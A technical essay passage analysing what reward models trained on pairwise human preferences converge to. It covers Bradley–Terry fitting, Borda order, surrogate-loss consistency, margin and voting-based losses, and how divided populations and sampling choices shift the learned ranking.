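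The low-noise condition is also stricter than it sounds. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, with a's utility 1 point above b's and b's 1 point above c's. Then a beats b 73 percent of the time, b beats c 73 percent of the time, and a beats c 88 percent of the time, which gives margins of 46, 46 and 76 percentage points. The margin of a over c is less than the sum of the other two, which is 92, so this population isn't low-noise, even though the logistic loss ranks it correctly.

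### The number of scores

A reward model gives each of n responses one score. Ramaswamy and Agarwal define the convex calibration dimension of a target error as the smallest number of values a method must learn to be consistent for that error, if it uses a convex loss and may turn the values into a ranking by any rule. This dimension can be as low as one for some target errors and almost as high as the number of possible labels for others.

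For pairwise disagreement, they show that this dimension grows at least in proportion to n². One number per pair is enough, and the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, grows at the same rate. A developer could estimate every win rate with the squared loss and then search for the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons. For ten responses, this means estimating 45 win rates instead of ten scores. The extra outputs make consistency possible, but the search is still NP-hard.

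A network that takes two responses together as input and predicts which one people prefer can represent all those win rates, including those that form cycles. Nash learning uses this kind of preference model.

### Aggregating labels before training

A developer can collect several comparisons for each prompt and combine them before fitting, instead of adding outputs. Cheng and Duchi (2026), in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, compare this with training on single comparisons. Their target ranking orders k responses by score. The score of response i is the sum, over every other response j, of the share of j's losses that were to i. In the earlier example of three summary lengths, where everyone chose the summary they valued more, medium scores 1.14, and short and long each score 0.93.

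They prove that with three or more responses, no convex surrogate trained on single comparisons is Fisher consistent for this ranking. Aggregating comparisons restores consistency once each prompt has at least as many comparisons as responses. Their method calculates the loss shares within each batch of comparisons, discards any batch in which some response never lost, and fits the scores to the remaining shares with squared error. This works because the shares average to the target and minimizing squared error recovers that average.

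The minimum is k comparisons because each comparison has only one loser and all k responses must lose at least once. At that minimum, the method cannot use most of its data. If every response is equally likely to lose, 22 percent of batches are usable with three responses and three comparisons, but only 0.04 percent with ten of each. In practice, a developer would need many more comparisons per prompt.

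Cheng and Duchi's impossibility result depends on the target. If we want to rank responses by wins minus losses, we can record +1 for the winner of each comparison, −1 for the loser and 0 for every other response, and fit the scores to these numbers with squared error. This loss is convex, uses single comparisons, and is minimized by the expected wins minus losses. When people compare all pairs equally often, these scores give the Borda order. Duchi and colleagues likewise find convex losses that are consistent for several search-engine measures when complete relevance scores are available. This works because the best ranking under those measures sorts items by an average, and pairwise disagreement has no such average.

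Cheng and Duchi also analyse a general form of majority voting, and show that as the number of repeated labels grows, voting makes almost any surrogate consistent if it would find the right answer from perfectly clean labels. But the vote discards information about how evenly people were split. If 60 percent of people prefer option a and a developer keeps only the majority verdict of 11 people, the verdict favours option a 75 percent of the time. The logistic gap rises from 0.41 to 1.12, and keeps growing as more people vote. Voting therefore makes the majority side easier to find, but the developer can no longer read the population's win rate directly from the gap.

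### Models that cannot give any score

All these results assume that a model can assign any scores, which a real network cannot quite do. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) ask whether a nearly optimal surrogate loss still guarantees a nearly optimal ranking error within a restricted class of models. They prove that there is no useful guarantee if, for any gap, however small, there are two distinct responses whose scores differ by less than that gap under every model in the class. They call such a class equicontinuous, though their condition is weaker than the usual definition.

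The proof uses a single pair on which everyone agrees. Suppose no model in the class can score the two responses more than 0.01 apart. A model that scores every response zero has a logistic loss of 0.693, and the best model has a loss of at least 0.688. The best model ranks the pair correctly, but the zero model ties the two responses, which Mohri and Zhong count as an error. A developer who stops training within 0.005 of the best loss could therefore end up with a model that gets every comparison wrong.

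In its abstract, *Mind the Gap* makes the stronger claim that minimising the surrogate to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. This is false if it refers to the loss itself, because every wrongly ordered or tied pair has a logistic loss of at least 0.693, so an overall loss near zero allows few errors. The theorem covers the excess over the best achievable loss, and that excess can be small even when the loss is large.

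It is also doubtful that the theorem applies to ordinary networks. If a network can rank a pair correctly and its outputs can grow without limit, multiplying them by a large enough number makes the gap between the two scores arbitrarily large. The condition therefore requires some bound on the scale of the scores. Mohri and Zhong argue that language models meet the condition because they are continuous, but later describe the same models as having unbounded outputs.

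They fix this by requiring a margin. If every model in the class scores the two responses in every pair at least γ apart, the excess ranking error is at most the excess logistic loss divided by γ. With a margin of 0.5, an excess loss of 0.01 means at most 2 percentage points of excess ranking error. But a continuous network cannot keep this margin if its preference between two responses reverses as the prompt gradually changes, because the difference in scores has to pass through zero. The practical version replaces φ(t) with φ(t − γ), so the loss penalises small correct gaps without forbidding them.

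Structure-aware consistency lets the margin vary from pair to pair. In SA-DPO, Mohri and Zhong's version of direct preference optimization, the margin is proportional to a measure of how much the two responses differ in meaning, so near-synonyms need less separation than very different answers. Their guarantee is for a loss that also divides each pair's contribution by φ(−γ), with γ set separately for that pair. The SA-DPO formula omits this division.

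Their guarantee has an additional term due to the margin, which is large when people disagree. Suppose 73 percent prefer a, the margin is 1, and the model is completely flexible. The additional term is then 0.52. Ranking the pair incorrectly raises the error from 27 to 73 percent, an excess of 0.46, which is below 0.52, so the guarantee does not rule out this mistake. Mohri and Zhong do show that the ordinary logistic loss is consistent on a finite set of pairs, but they assume that everyone agrees on every pair and that the network can rank all the pairs correctly.

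Margins also distort the recovered win rates. When η is 73 percent, a margin of 1 raises the best gap from 0.99 to 1.64, which corresponds to a win rate of 84 percent under the Bradley–Terry model. Under SA-DPO, two pairs with the same win rate can get different gaps because the responses in one pair differ more in wording.

SA-DPO improved ranking accuracy in experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. On the most ambiguous fifth of pairs, it ranked 70 percent correctly, compared with 59 percent for DPO and 65 percent for SimPO, which uses a fixed margin. On pairs with clearly different meanings, SA-DPO ranked 79 percent correctly, DPO 77 percent and SimPO 78 percent. These results suggest that variable margins help networks learn the labels, but the experiments did not test whether the scores represent a divided population.

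### Getting only the order right

Sun and colleagues call their weaker goal of correct ordering "order consistency". It doesn't require accurate probabilities, so they argue that techniques for improving a classifier's accuracy should help reward models too.

Nobody observes the true utility, so the theorem links a model's agreement with human labels to its agreement with the true order. The theorem assumes that annotators are more likely to choose correctly when the difference in true utility is larger. The result requires almost perfect agreement with the labels. For example, if annotators are right at least 99.5 percent of the time on every pair, a model that matches 99.95 percent of labels will order at least 91 percent of pairs correctly. If the model matches only 99 percent of labels, one choice of the theorem's constants guarantees the correct order for just 50 percent of pairs.

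Preference data are much noisier than this. InstructGPT's reward models matched only about 72 percent of labels, and if a population splits 73 to 27 on every pair, no model can match more than 73 percent, however good its ranking is. More importantly, when people have different utilities, there is no single true order to recover.

Sun and colleagues use order consistency to motivate a simpler training method. They split each pair into two examples, one labeled as a win and one as a loss, and train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won. They use the classifier's log-odds as the reward. With unlimited data, a flexible classifier learns each response's Borda score, so for a divided population this method also implements a voting rule, Borda count.

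### Losses modelled on voting rules

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, choose a voting rule first and then design a loss to match it. When a person picks a over b, their Soft Kemeny loss is σ(−t/τ). This is near 0 if the model clearly ranks a first and near 1 if it clearly ranks b first, and a smaller τ makes the change sharper. As τ shrinks to zero, the expected loss becomes the pairwise disagreement error, and An and colleagues prove that the loss's minimisers approach the Kemeny ranking, or the closest ranking the model can represent.

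This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because the loss isn't convex and the proof assumes that its minimum has already been found. Training can stall before reaching it. At τ = 0.1, a pair scored in the wrong order by a gap of 1 produces a gradient about 5,500 times smaller than a tied pair does, so large mistakes are hard to correct. With the logistic loss, larger mistakes produce larger gradients.

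Under soft Kemeny, the sizes of the gaps between scores also stop being meaningful. On a single pair, the expected loss is η − (2η − 1) · σ(t/τ), which keeps falling as the gap t grows, even if only 51 percent of people prefer a. The loss therefore has no finite optimum for later KL-penalised training to use.

The Soft Copeland loss rewards the correct order by an amount that levels off as the score gap t grows, and subtracts a penalty proportional to t² to keep the gap finite. An and colleagues prove that the optimal gap on a single pair has the sign of the majority preference. But their limit theorem counts each response's wins by the learned scores rather than the population's majorities, so it doesn't establish that minimising the loss gives the population's Copeland ranking.

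The loss approaches other rules at its extremes. If the reward becomes a sharp step and the penalty vanishes, each pair contributes −(2η − 1) when the model ranks the pair as the majority does and +(2η − 1) when it doesn't. Up to constants, this is the pairwise disagreement error, so the limit is the Kemeny ranking. If the penalty is strong, the gaps stay so small that the reward is almost linear, and the loss becomes a least-squares fit, which ranks by Borda score when people compare every pair equally often. Copeland and Kemeny agree when majorities form no cycles, but they can disagree on cyclic populations, where a new rule would matter most.

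An and colleagues tested the losses on simulated preferences among five, seven or nine responses. Soft Kemeny came closer to the Kemeny ranking than the logistic loss did. Soft Copeland found the Copeland winner when majorities were stable, but was sensitive to near-ties. They report that the logistic loss stayed far from the Kemeny ranking in every setting, even when the population had one transitive set of utilities. That case is surprising, because if people compare all pairs equally often, the Borda, majority and utility orders should match, and the logistic fit should recover that order. The logistic loss may not have been fully minimized. The experiments fitted a separate free score for each response, so they do not show whether Soft Kemeny or Soft Copeland can train a language model.

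## What the Bradley–Terry fit converges to

With unlimited data on a single pair, minimizing the logistic loss gives the score gap that reproduces the win rate. With three or more responses to a prompt, an exact fit may be impossible, because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, and a divided population's win rates may not allow that. The fit still converges to definite scores if the comparisons are connected enough. Under conditions that developers only partly meet, those scores rank responses by Borda score, and the ranking can depend on which responses people compare.

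### When one score per response is enough

Let ℓ(a, b) be the log-odds that people choose a over b. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, ℓ(a, b) = r(a) − r(b). Around a cycle of three responses, this gives

ℓ(a, b) + ℓ(b, c) + ℓ(c, a) = 0,

because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Longer cycles cancel in the same way.

Conversely, if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle, we can give one response a score of zero and score every other response by adding the log-odds along a chain of comparisons that leads to it. Two chains between the same responses form a cycle, so they must give the same score. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves this criterion for any connected set of comparisons in which no win rate is exactly 0 or 1. For example, if a beats b at odds of 3 to 1 and b beats c at odds of 5 to 1, then a must beat c at odds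 of 15 to 1, or 94 percent of the time.

A mixed population can break this condition even if each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types, one valuing three responses at 1, 2 and 3 and the other at 1, 2 and 4. The log-odds are 1.00 for the second response over the first and 1.42 for the third over the second. The condition requires the log-odds for the third over the first to be their sum, 2.42, but the actual figure is 2.40. The corresponding win rates are 91.9 and 91.7 percent, a difference that would take tens of thousands of comparisons to detect.

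The Bradley–Terry model can fit a population's win rates perfectly even when people disagree. In the earlier example of three summary lengths, everyone chose the summary they valued more. Scores of 0.69 for medium and zero for the other two reproduce every win rate, although medium has the lowest average utility. A good fit is therefore no evidence that people agree, or that the scores measure how much they value the responses.

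Xing tested the cycle condition on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores could represent made up 4.2 percent of their total squared size. In simulations where the Bradley–Terry model was exactly true, sampling noise alone produced 2.5 percent on average, and rarely as much as 4.2 percent (p = 0.008). The misfit is real but small, at 0.0034 bits per comparison, some of which is noise. Counting ties as half a win for each side raised the p-value to 0.06. The data also pool votes from many people on many prompts, so the cycles may not come from people disagreeing about the same answers.

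Most reward-model data cannot be tested this way, because a prompt with two responses has one pair and no cycle. An InstructGPT ranking of nine responses has 36 pairs but only 8 independent score gaps, which leaves 28 separate conditions for the win rates to meet.

### Winners and losers from separate sources

Pukdee and colleagues connect the cycle condition to the way a developer builds a dataset. Suppose that for each prompt a program draws the winner from one distribution, p₊, and independently draws the loser from another, p₋. The chance of a record in which a beats b is p₊(a) · p₋(b), and the chance of the reverse is p₊(b) · p₋(a). The odds of a over b are therefore

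[p₊(a) / p₋(a)] ÷ [p₊(b) / p₋(b)],

and the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly, with r(a) = ln[p₊(a) / p₋(a)].

For example, suppose a strong language model writes a, b and c with probabilities 60, 30 and 10 percent, and a weak one writes them with probabilities 20, 30 and 50 percent. If a developer labels every answer from the strong model as the winner, the scores are 1.10, 0 and −1.61, and the odds are 3 to 1, 5 to 1 and 15 to 1, as above. Each score measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write that answer. The fit is perfect because of how the data were constructed, and no person has compared the answers.

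Conversely, Pukdee and colleagues prove that if a Bradley–Terry model fits the win rates, some dataset with independent winners and losers has those same win rates, but the actual dataset need not be independent. In ordinary preference data, winners and losers are never independent if each response sometimes wins and sometimes loses, because independent draws would occasionally pick the same response as both winner and loser, whereas people always compare two different responses. Drawing winners and losers independently is therefore a way to make data that the model fits, but checking for independence is a poor test of whether the model fits data that people have already labeled.

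### The closest Bradley–Terry model

When no scores match all the win rates, the fit has to compromise. Let η be the win rate of a over b and q the model's prediction, σ(r(a) − r(b)). The average logistic loss on the pair splits into two parts:

−η ln q − (1 − η) ln(1 − q) = H(η) + KL(η ‖ q).

H(η) is the loss of a model that predicts the win rate exactly, so it reflects only how divided people are. The other part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two weighted coins,

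KL(η ‖ q) = η ln(η/q) + (1 − η) ln[(1 − η)/(1 − q)],

which is zero when q = η and positive otherwise. If 73 percent of people prefer a and the model gives both responses the same score, the loss of 0.69 consists of 0.58 from the division of opinion and 0.11 from the wrong prediction. Training can reduce only the 0.11.

Averaging over pairs gives the theorem of Pukdee and colleagues that the population optimum is the Bradley–Terry model with the smallest average divergence from the true win rates, with each pair weighted by how often people compare it. If an exact fit exists, the optimum therefore matches the win rate of every pair that people compare. The predicted win rate for a pair that nobody compares comes entirely from the other pairs. Xing shows that when all the win rates are close to 50 percent, the fit is approximately a least-squares fit to the log-odds, with the same weights.

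Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a population in which the compromise changes the ranking. Sixty percent of people rank a above b above c, 30 percent rank b above c above a, and 10 percent rank c above b above a. If everyone chooses according to their ranking and people compare all pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are 1.17 for b, 1.03 for a and 0 for c.

| Pair | Actual win rate | Fitted win rate |
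|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 46% |
| a over c | 60% | 74% |
| b over c | 90% | 76% |

The fit ranks b first, although 60 percent of people prefer a to both b and c. On their own, the two comparisons with c would put a only 0.41 above c but b 2.20 above c, and so b above a. That conflicts with the majority preference for a over b, but the total error is smallest when b ranks above a.

### Why the order is the Borda order

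The fitted win rates in this example are wrong for every pair, but each response's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual ones. Response a's predicted rates of 0.46 and 0.74 add up to 1.20, as do its actual rates of 0.60 and 0.60. Both totals are 1.30 for b and 0.50 for c. The totals match at any optimum where each response has its own freely adjustable score and people compare all pairs equally often.

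To see why, write p(a, c) for the win rate of a over c. Raising r(a) changes the loss on that pair at the rate σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c). At the optimum, these slopes add up to zero over all of a's rivals, so

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c), summing over every c other than a.

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for *a* if *a* meets each rival once, and the right side is the actual number.

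Now add ½ to both sides, as if a also met itself and tied. The left side becomes G(r(a)), where

G(s) = Σ σ(s − r(c)), summing over all the responses, including a.

G is the same function for every response, and it increases with s because σ does. One response therefore has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has more actual wins. Dividing a response's wins by its number of rivals gives its Borda score, so the fitted scores and the Borda scores rank the responses in the same order.

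This is Theorem 3.1 of Siththaranjan and colleagues, who prove it by contradiction. The last line of their printed proof has its inequality signs reversed, but the argument works with the signs corrected. Their version allows a penalty on the squares of the scores, which keeps the optimum finite even if one response always wins. The penalty adds another increasing term to G, so the order doesn't change.

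The theorem determines only the order of the scores. The gaps between them depend on the shape of G, and therefore on which other responses are in the set.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labelers can sometimes gain by lying when Borda count aggregates their preferences. In the example above, b leads a by 1.30 wins to 1.20. If one in five of the people who rank a first falsely chose c over b, b's win rate against c would fall from 90 to 78 percent, and its total would fall to 1.18. The fit would then rank a first, although nobody had changed their answers about a.

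### An exact result for squared loss

The squared loss gives the Borda scores themselves, up to a change of scale. On a single pair, its best gap is a's margin over c, m(a, c) = 2p(a, c) − 1, and the expected loss equals a constant plus [t − m(a, c)]², where t = r(a) − r(c). With n responses, free scores and equally frequent pairs, setting the slope for r(a) to zero gives

Σ [r(a) − r(c)] = Σ m(a, c), summing over every c other than a.

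Only differences between scores matter, so we can choose scores that add up to zero. The left side is then n · r(a). If B(a) is a's Borda score, the right side is (n − 1) · [2B(a) − 1], and therefore

r(a) = [(n − 1)/n] · [2B(a) − 1].

This is an affine function of the Borda score. In the example, the Borda scores of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.25 for a, b and c become 0.13, 0.20 and −0.33. The logistic scores have nearly the same relative spacing, with a about one eighth of the way down from b to c in both fits.

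### What the proof assumes

The first step of the proof needs free scores, because it sets the slope to zero for each response separately. A neural network cannot adjust one response's score without moving others. For each network weight w, training instead reaches a point where

Σ [predicted wins of a − actual wins of a] · ∂r(a)/∂w = 0, summing over all responses a.

A network can meet this condition while predicting too many wins for some responses and too few for others, and its rewards may then not rank the responses in Borda order.

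The second step requires every response to be compared with the same mix of rivals. Shirali and colleagues show that people need not compare all pairs equally often if the developer draws both responses independently from one distribution D. Each rival c then has weight proportional to D(c), whichever response it is compared with, so G is still the same function for all responses. The fit ranks responses by a Borda score with these weights, and the result also covers DPO's implicit scores. With independent draws, the squared loss also remains an exact affine function of the weighted score, if we count drawing the same response twice as a tie.

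Two samples from the same language model meet this condition. It fails if a developer always pairs a new model's answer with an old model's, or chooses pairs for their similarity. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model is exactly true, with utilities of 3 for a and c, 1 for b and 0 for d. If a is compared only with c, while b is usually compared with d, then a wins 50 percent of its comparisons and b wins nearly 73 percent. The fit still places a above b by 2 points, as long as a few comparisons between b and c link the two pairs. In this case, the fit is better than raw win totals because it corrects for the strength of the opposition.

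In small simulations, trained models have stayed close to the theory. Siththaranjan and colleagues used responses numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued a response below 0.8 at its own number. Above 0.8, half the population valued a response at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero. Average utility rises steadily across the range, but the Borda score drops from about 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8. The learned scores closely followed the Borda score. Shirali and colleagues simulated 40 possible responses and three types of user, and DPO's ranking also largely matched the Borda order. Neither experiment used text, where a network has to score responses that nobody has compared.

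### Which responses people compare

A response's Borda score depends on which responses it is compared with, so a developer can change the fitted ranking without changing anyone's opinion. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with the two equally common types from their earlier Borda reversal, but with a third response that both types value at 4.

| | First response | Second response | Third response |
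|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average utility | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Win rate against the third | 57.5% | 52.0% | n/a |

The second response narrowly beats the first, winning 50.2 percent of their comparisons. The first does better against the third, and this advantage matters more when the third appears more often. If the developer draws the first two responses equally often and each draw has a 2 percent chance of producing the third, the third appears in about 8 percent of comparisons between different responses, and the fit ranks the second response highest. If the chance per draw is 4 percent, the third appears in about 14 percent of those comparisons, and the fit ranks the first response highest. The ranking changes at about 3.7 percent per draw. More data would not resolve the disagreement, because each ranking is the correct limit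 for its own sampling distribution. The second response has a higher average utility than the first regardless of how often the third is drawn.

The first two scores in this example differ by less than 0.01 at both 2 and 4 percent, so training with a moderate KL penalty would treat the two responses almost identically. But a developer who keeps only the top-scoring response would notice the switch.

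Larger reversals are easy to construct. In the population where 60 percent rank a first, a leads when the chance of drawing c is below 25 percent, and b leads when it is higher. If the developer draws a and b equally often, a leads by 0.25 when the chance of drawing c is 10 percent, and b leads by 0.46 when it is 50 percent.

Noisier choices can also reverse the order, as they did with the summaries. If the developer draws the three responses in the table equally often, the first response ranks highest, but Shirali and colleagues note that halving β returns the second to the top.

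### A test on survey questions

To see how often sampling could matter for real opinions, Shirali and colleagues examined 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated each party's utilities as they had for the earlier question about electric vehicles, and computed the Borda order with all answers sampled equally. They then used a program to search for the smallest change in sampling that would alter that order.

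For 306 questions, or 20 percent, some change altered the order of the answers, and for 136 of these it could alter which answer came first. In half of the 306, a shift of less than 0.23 in total variation (the amount of probability that has to move from some answers to others) was enough to alter the order. For the electric-vehicle question, a shift of 0.2 changed the top answer.

Shirali and colleagues call a shift of this size modest, but with four equally likely answers, a shift of 0.23 could cut one answer from 25 to 2 percent and raise another from 25 to 48 percent. The program also searched for the most damaging direction, which a developer would reach only by accident. However, nothing keeps a developer's sampling close to uniform, since a language model writes some answers far more often than others, and each round of training changes which ones.

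In the other 1,213 questions, no sampling distribution can reverse the order of any two answers. The higher-ranked answer must therefore do at least as well as the other against every answer in the set, because if it did worse against one of them, sampling that one heavily enough would reverse the order. This includes their comparison with each other, so the Borda order agrees with the majority on every pair. The estimate treats each party as a single type. Shirali and colleagues suggest that the groups often answered alike, and a finer division of the population might reveal more conflicts.

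### Majorities and unanimous preferences

Social choice theorists judge an aggregation rule by axioms, conditions that any reasonable rule should meet. Under one axiom, if responses can be ordered so that a majority prefers each one to every response below it, the rule should return that order. Bradley–Terry fitting fails this test in the population with 60 percent for *a*, where it places another response above the one most people rank first. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that a broad class of similar models can contradict majority preferences, but also that these models satisfy a form of Pareto efficiency and respond in the right direction to extra votes.

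Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that award points for each place in a person's ranking, Borda is the only one, up to rescaling, whose results can be determined from win rates. Switching to another such rule would therefore not help a developer who has only win rates.

Pareto optimality is a weaker requirement than following majorities. It requires only that *a* rank above *b* if everyone prefers *a* to *b*. Free scores meet this requirement when the developer draws pairs independently. Anyone who prefers *b* to a third response also prefers *a* to it, so *a* does at least as well as *b* against every other response. Since *a* also wins every direct comparison with *b*, it has the higher Borda score.

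This guarantee can fail when the reward is restricted. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that Bradley–Terry fitting can violate Pareto optimality when the reward must be linear, meaning a weighted sum of a response's features.

Suppose the features are length and accuracy. Sixty percent of people give length a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 0.1, while the other 40 percent give length a weight of −1 and accuracy a weight of 1. Everyone prefers more accuracy and always picks the response they value more. In half the comparisons, the responses differ only in length, by one unit. In the other half, one response is three units longer and one unit more accurate. The 60 percent choose the longer response in both kinds of comparison, and the 40 percent choose the shorter one.

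Both win rates are 60 percent, so both score gaps should be 0.41. The first kind of comparison gives length a weight of 0.41. In the second, three units of length contribute 1.22, so accuracy must have a weight of −0.81 to bring the gap back to 0.41. The reward model therefore penalises accuracy, even though everyone wants it. This happens because a linear reward gives three units of length three times the effect of one, while the actual win rate stays at 60 percent because everyone who likes length already chooses the longer response when it is only one unit longer.

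Adding a few comparisons between responses that differ only in accuracy would correct this mistake. The weight would turn positive once these comparisons were about 4 percent as common as each of the other two kinds. The final layer of a neural reward model is also linear, but the network learns the features that go into it, so it is better able to avoid such errors than a model with two fixed features.

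Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) reply in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities under what they consider plausible assumptions about preferences. By the Borda theorem, one sufficient condition with free scores and independent draws is that whenever a majority prefers a to b, a also does at least as well as b against every third response. A population with shared utilities and Bradley–Terry noise always meets this condition, and by the estimates above, so do four fifths of the Pew questions.

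The condition fails when a majority's favourite is many other people's last choice. In the population where 60 percent favour a, the other 40 percent rank it last, while b beats c by 90 percent to 10. The reply is therefore most convincing for prompts where people broadly agree on what makes a good answer, such as arithmetic or grammar. On questions that divide people, a developer would have to check the win rates before assuming the fitted reward follows the majority.

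## When the fit recovers average utility, and why it cannot always do so

With only two responses, the Borda order, the majority order and the logistic fit's order are the same. The lower-ranked response can still have the higher average utility, because a majority with a weak preference can outvote a minority with a strong one.

### A minority with more at stake

Suppose that response a is worse than response b by 1 for 80 percent of people and better by 5 for the other 20 percent. Everyone chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. The average difference in utility is

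0.8 · (−1) + 0.2 · 5 = +0.2,

so a is the better response on average. People in the larger group pick a with probability σ(−1), or 26.9 percent, and people in the smaller group pick it with probability σ(5), or 99.3 percent. The win rate of a is therefore

0.8 · 0.269 + 0.2 · 0.993 = 0.414.

The fitted score gap is the log-odds of this win rate, ln(0.414/0.586) = −0.35, so the fit ranks b first even though nothing went wrong in training. If a developer then trains a language model on these scores with a KL penalty of λ = 0.1, starting from a model that is equally likely to write either response, the trained model writes response a 3 percent of the time. It would write response a 88 percent of the time if the score gap were the true average difference.

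Stronger preferences in the smaller group can't correct this, because its members already pick a almost every time. If a were worth 1,000 more than b to each of them, the average difference would be 199.2, but a's win rate would rise only to 41.5 percent and the fitted gap to −0.34. The fitted gap would favour a only if the group were larger. If choosing a over b gives each minority member a gain of 5 and everyone else a loss of 1, average utility favours a once the minority exceeds a sixth of the population, but a's win rate doesn't reach one half until the minority is 32 percent.

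Shirali and colleagues give an example in which the minority is harmed. Nine tenths of people value one response 0.5 above another, while the other tenth find it offensive and value it 10.5 below. The offensive response wins 56 percent of comparisons, although its average utility is 0.6 lower. These examples concern the order of two responses, which is a separate question from how much average utility such errors can lose. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) is more pessimistic about that loss than *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues).

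### Why strong preferences count for less than their size

The logistic curve is nearly straight around zero, where each unit of utility difference changes the chance of picking a by about 25 percentage points. If it stayed straight, the win rate would differ from one half by a quarter of the average difference, so we could calculate the average from the win rate. But a probability can't exceed 1, so the curve flattens. In the example, a difference of −1 lowers the chance of picking a by 23 points from one half, and a difference of +5 raises it by 49. The preference that is five times as strong has only about twice the effect, so a group four times as large with the weaker preference outweighs it.

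Fitting one score to people who disagree doesn't by itself cause the error. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that least-squares regression would converge to the average utility if people could report their utilities directly. In the example, the reported differences of −1 and +5 would give a fitted difference of 0.2. The logistic fit instead averages people's choices, after the logistic curve has compressed the strong preferences.

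Write L for the utility difference of a randomly chosen person, and E for the average over people. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, put the problem in these terms: single comparisons reveal E[σ(βL)], while the target is E[L], and one can be above one half while the other is below zero. Shirali and colleagues find the same mismatch in the derivation of DPO, which works for a divided population only if E[σ(L)] is close to σ(E[L]). To measure the error, they expand the curve around the mean difference m, where v is the variance of L:

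E[σ(L)] ≈ σ(m) + ½ · σ″(m) · v.

The second derivative σ″(m) is negative when m is positive and positive when m is negative, so disagreement pulls the win rate towards one half. Dividing the last term by the slope of the curve converts it into an error in the score gap:

fitted gap ≈ m − ½ · v · [2σ(m) − 1].

The effect is easiest to see with two equally common groups whose average difference is always 1.

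| Differences in the two groups | Variance | Win rate of a | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| −1 and 3 | 4 | 61.1% | 0.45 |
| −3 and 5 | 16 | 52.0% | 0.08 |

The formula gives 0.77 for the second row, close to the true 0.80. For the third row it gives 0.08 instead of 0.45, because a second-order expansion is accurate only when people's differences are fairly close to their mean.

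However large the variance in this table, the fitted gap stays positive. Disagreement alone shrinks the gap, and reversing the order of two responses takes a lopsided distribution as well, such as a small group with strong feelings facing a large group with weak ones. In the 80/20 example the variance is 5.76, and the second-order formula predicts a win rate of 47.9 percent. That is on the correct side of one half, but it explains only about half of the fall from σ(0.2), which is 55.0 percent, to the actual 41.4. Expanding around zero instead shows the effect of lopsidedness:

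E[σ(L)] ≈ ½ + ¼ · (E[L] − E[L³]/12).

Cubing magnifies large differences, so a few people with strong preferences can make E[L³] large while E[L] stays small. This formula, too, is accurate only for modest differences.

The result also depends on how noisily people choose, since choices depend on β times the utility difference. In the 80/20 example, with utilities unchanged, a wins 23.8 percent of comparisons at β = 3, 48.7 percent at β = 0.5 and 50.6 percent at β = 0.25. The fit ranks the responses correctly when β is below about 0.37. Noisier choices improve the ranking because, across many people who waver, the share choosing each response reflects how strongly they prefer it. If people always picked the response they prefer, their choices would show only which one that is. However, a developer would need about 30,000 comparisons to tell a win rate of 50.6 percent from an even split.

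### When the order comes out right

The fit is most reliable when everybody has the same utility differences, because the Bradley–Terry model is then true of the population and the fit recovers the differences exactly. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, point out that standard statistical theory guarantees this for a single annotator. It also holds for many annotators if their utilities differ only by constants. Assuming shared utility differences is reasonable for arithmetic, where people who disagree about an answer have mostly made mistakes, but the assumption is false when people disagree because they want different things.

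Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a more general result in their Theorem 3.2. Suppose a person's utility for a response is the population average for that response plus a personal deviation, and the person always picks the response with the higher total. If the deviations are independent across responses and all follow the same distribution, the fit ranks responses by average utility. (The theorem also requires that the difference between two deviations has some chance of falling in any interval just above zero, however short, so that even a small advantage in average utility changes some choices.)

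The proof compares two responses, a and b, where a has the higher average utility. Response a does at least as well as b against any third response, because a's total has the same distribution as b's, shifted upwards. It also beats b more than half the time. Response a therefore has the higher Borda score, so the fit ranks it above b, since under uniform sampling the fit ranks responses by Borda score.

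The theorem covers only the order of the average utilities, not the sizes of the differences between them. If the deviations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an average difference of 1 produces a win rate of 76 percent and a fitted gap of 1.15. With a standard deviation of 3, the same average difference produces a win rate of 59 percent and a fitted gap of 0.38. The fitted gaps equal the average differences only if the difference between two deviations follows the logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley–Terry model again.

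Independent deviations describe slips and moods well, but not a lasting taste for brevity, which raises a person's utility for most short answers at once. Some responses also divide people more than others. A joke about religion delights some readers and offends others, while a bland reply may get almost the same utility from everyone.

The assumption also implies that people's utility differences for any pair lie symmetrically around their average, because the difference between two independent draws from one distribution is as likely to be d above zero as d below it. In the 80/20 example, 80 percent of people lie 1.2 below the average and 20 percent lie 4.8 above it, so the assumption cannot hold there. The Pell Grant example of Siththaranjan and colleagues is asymmetric in the same way.

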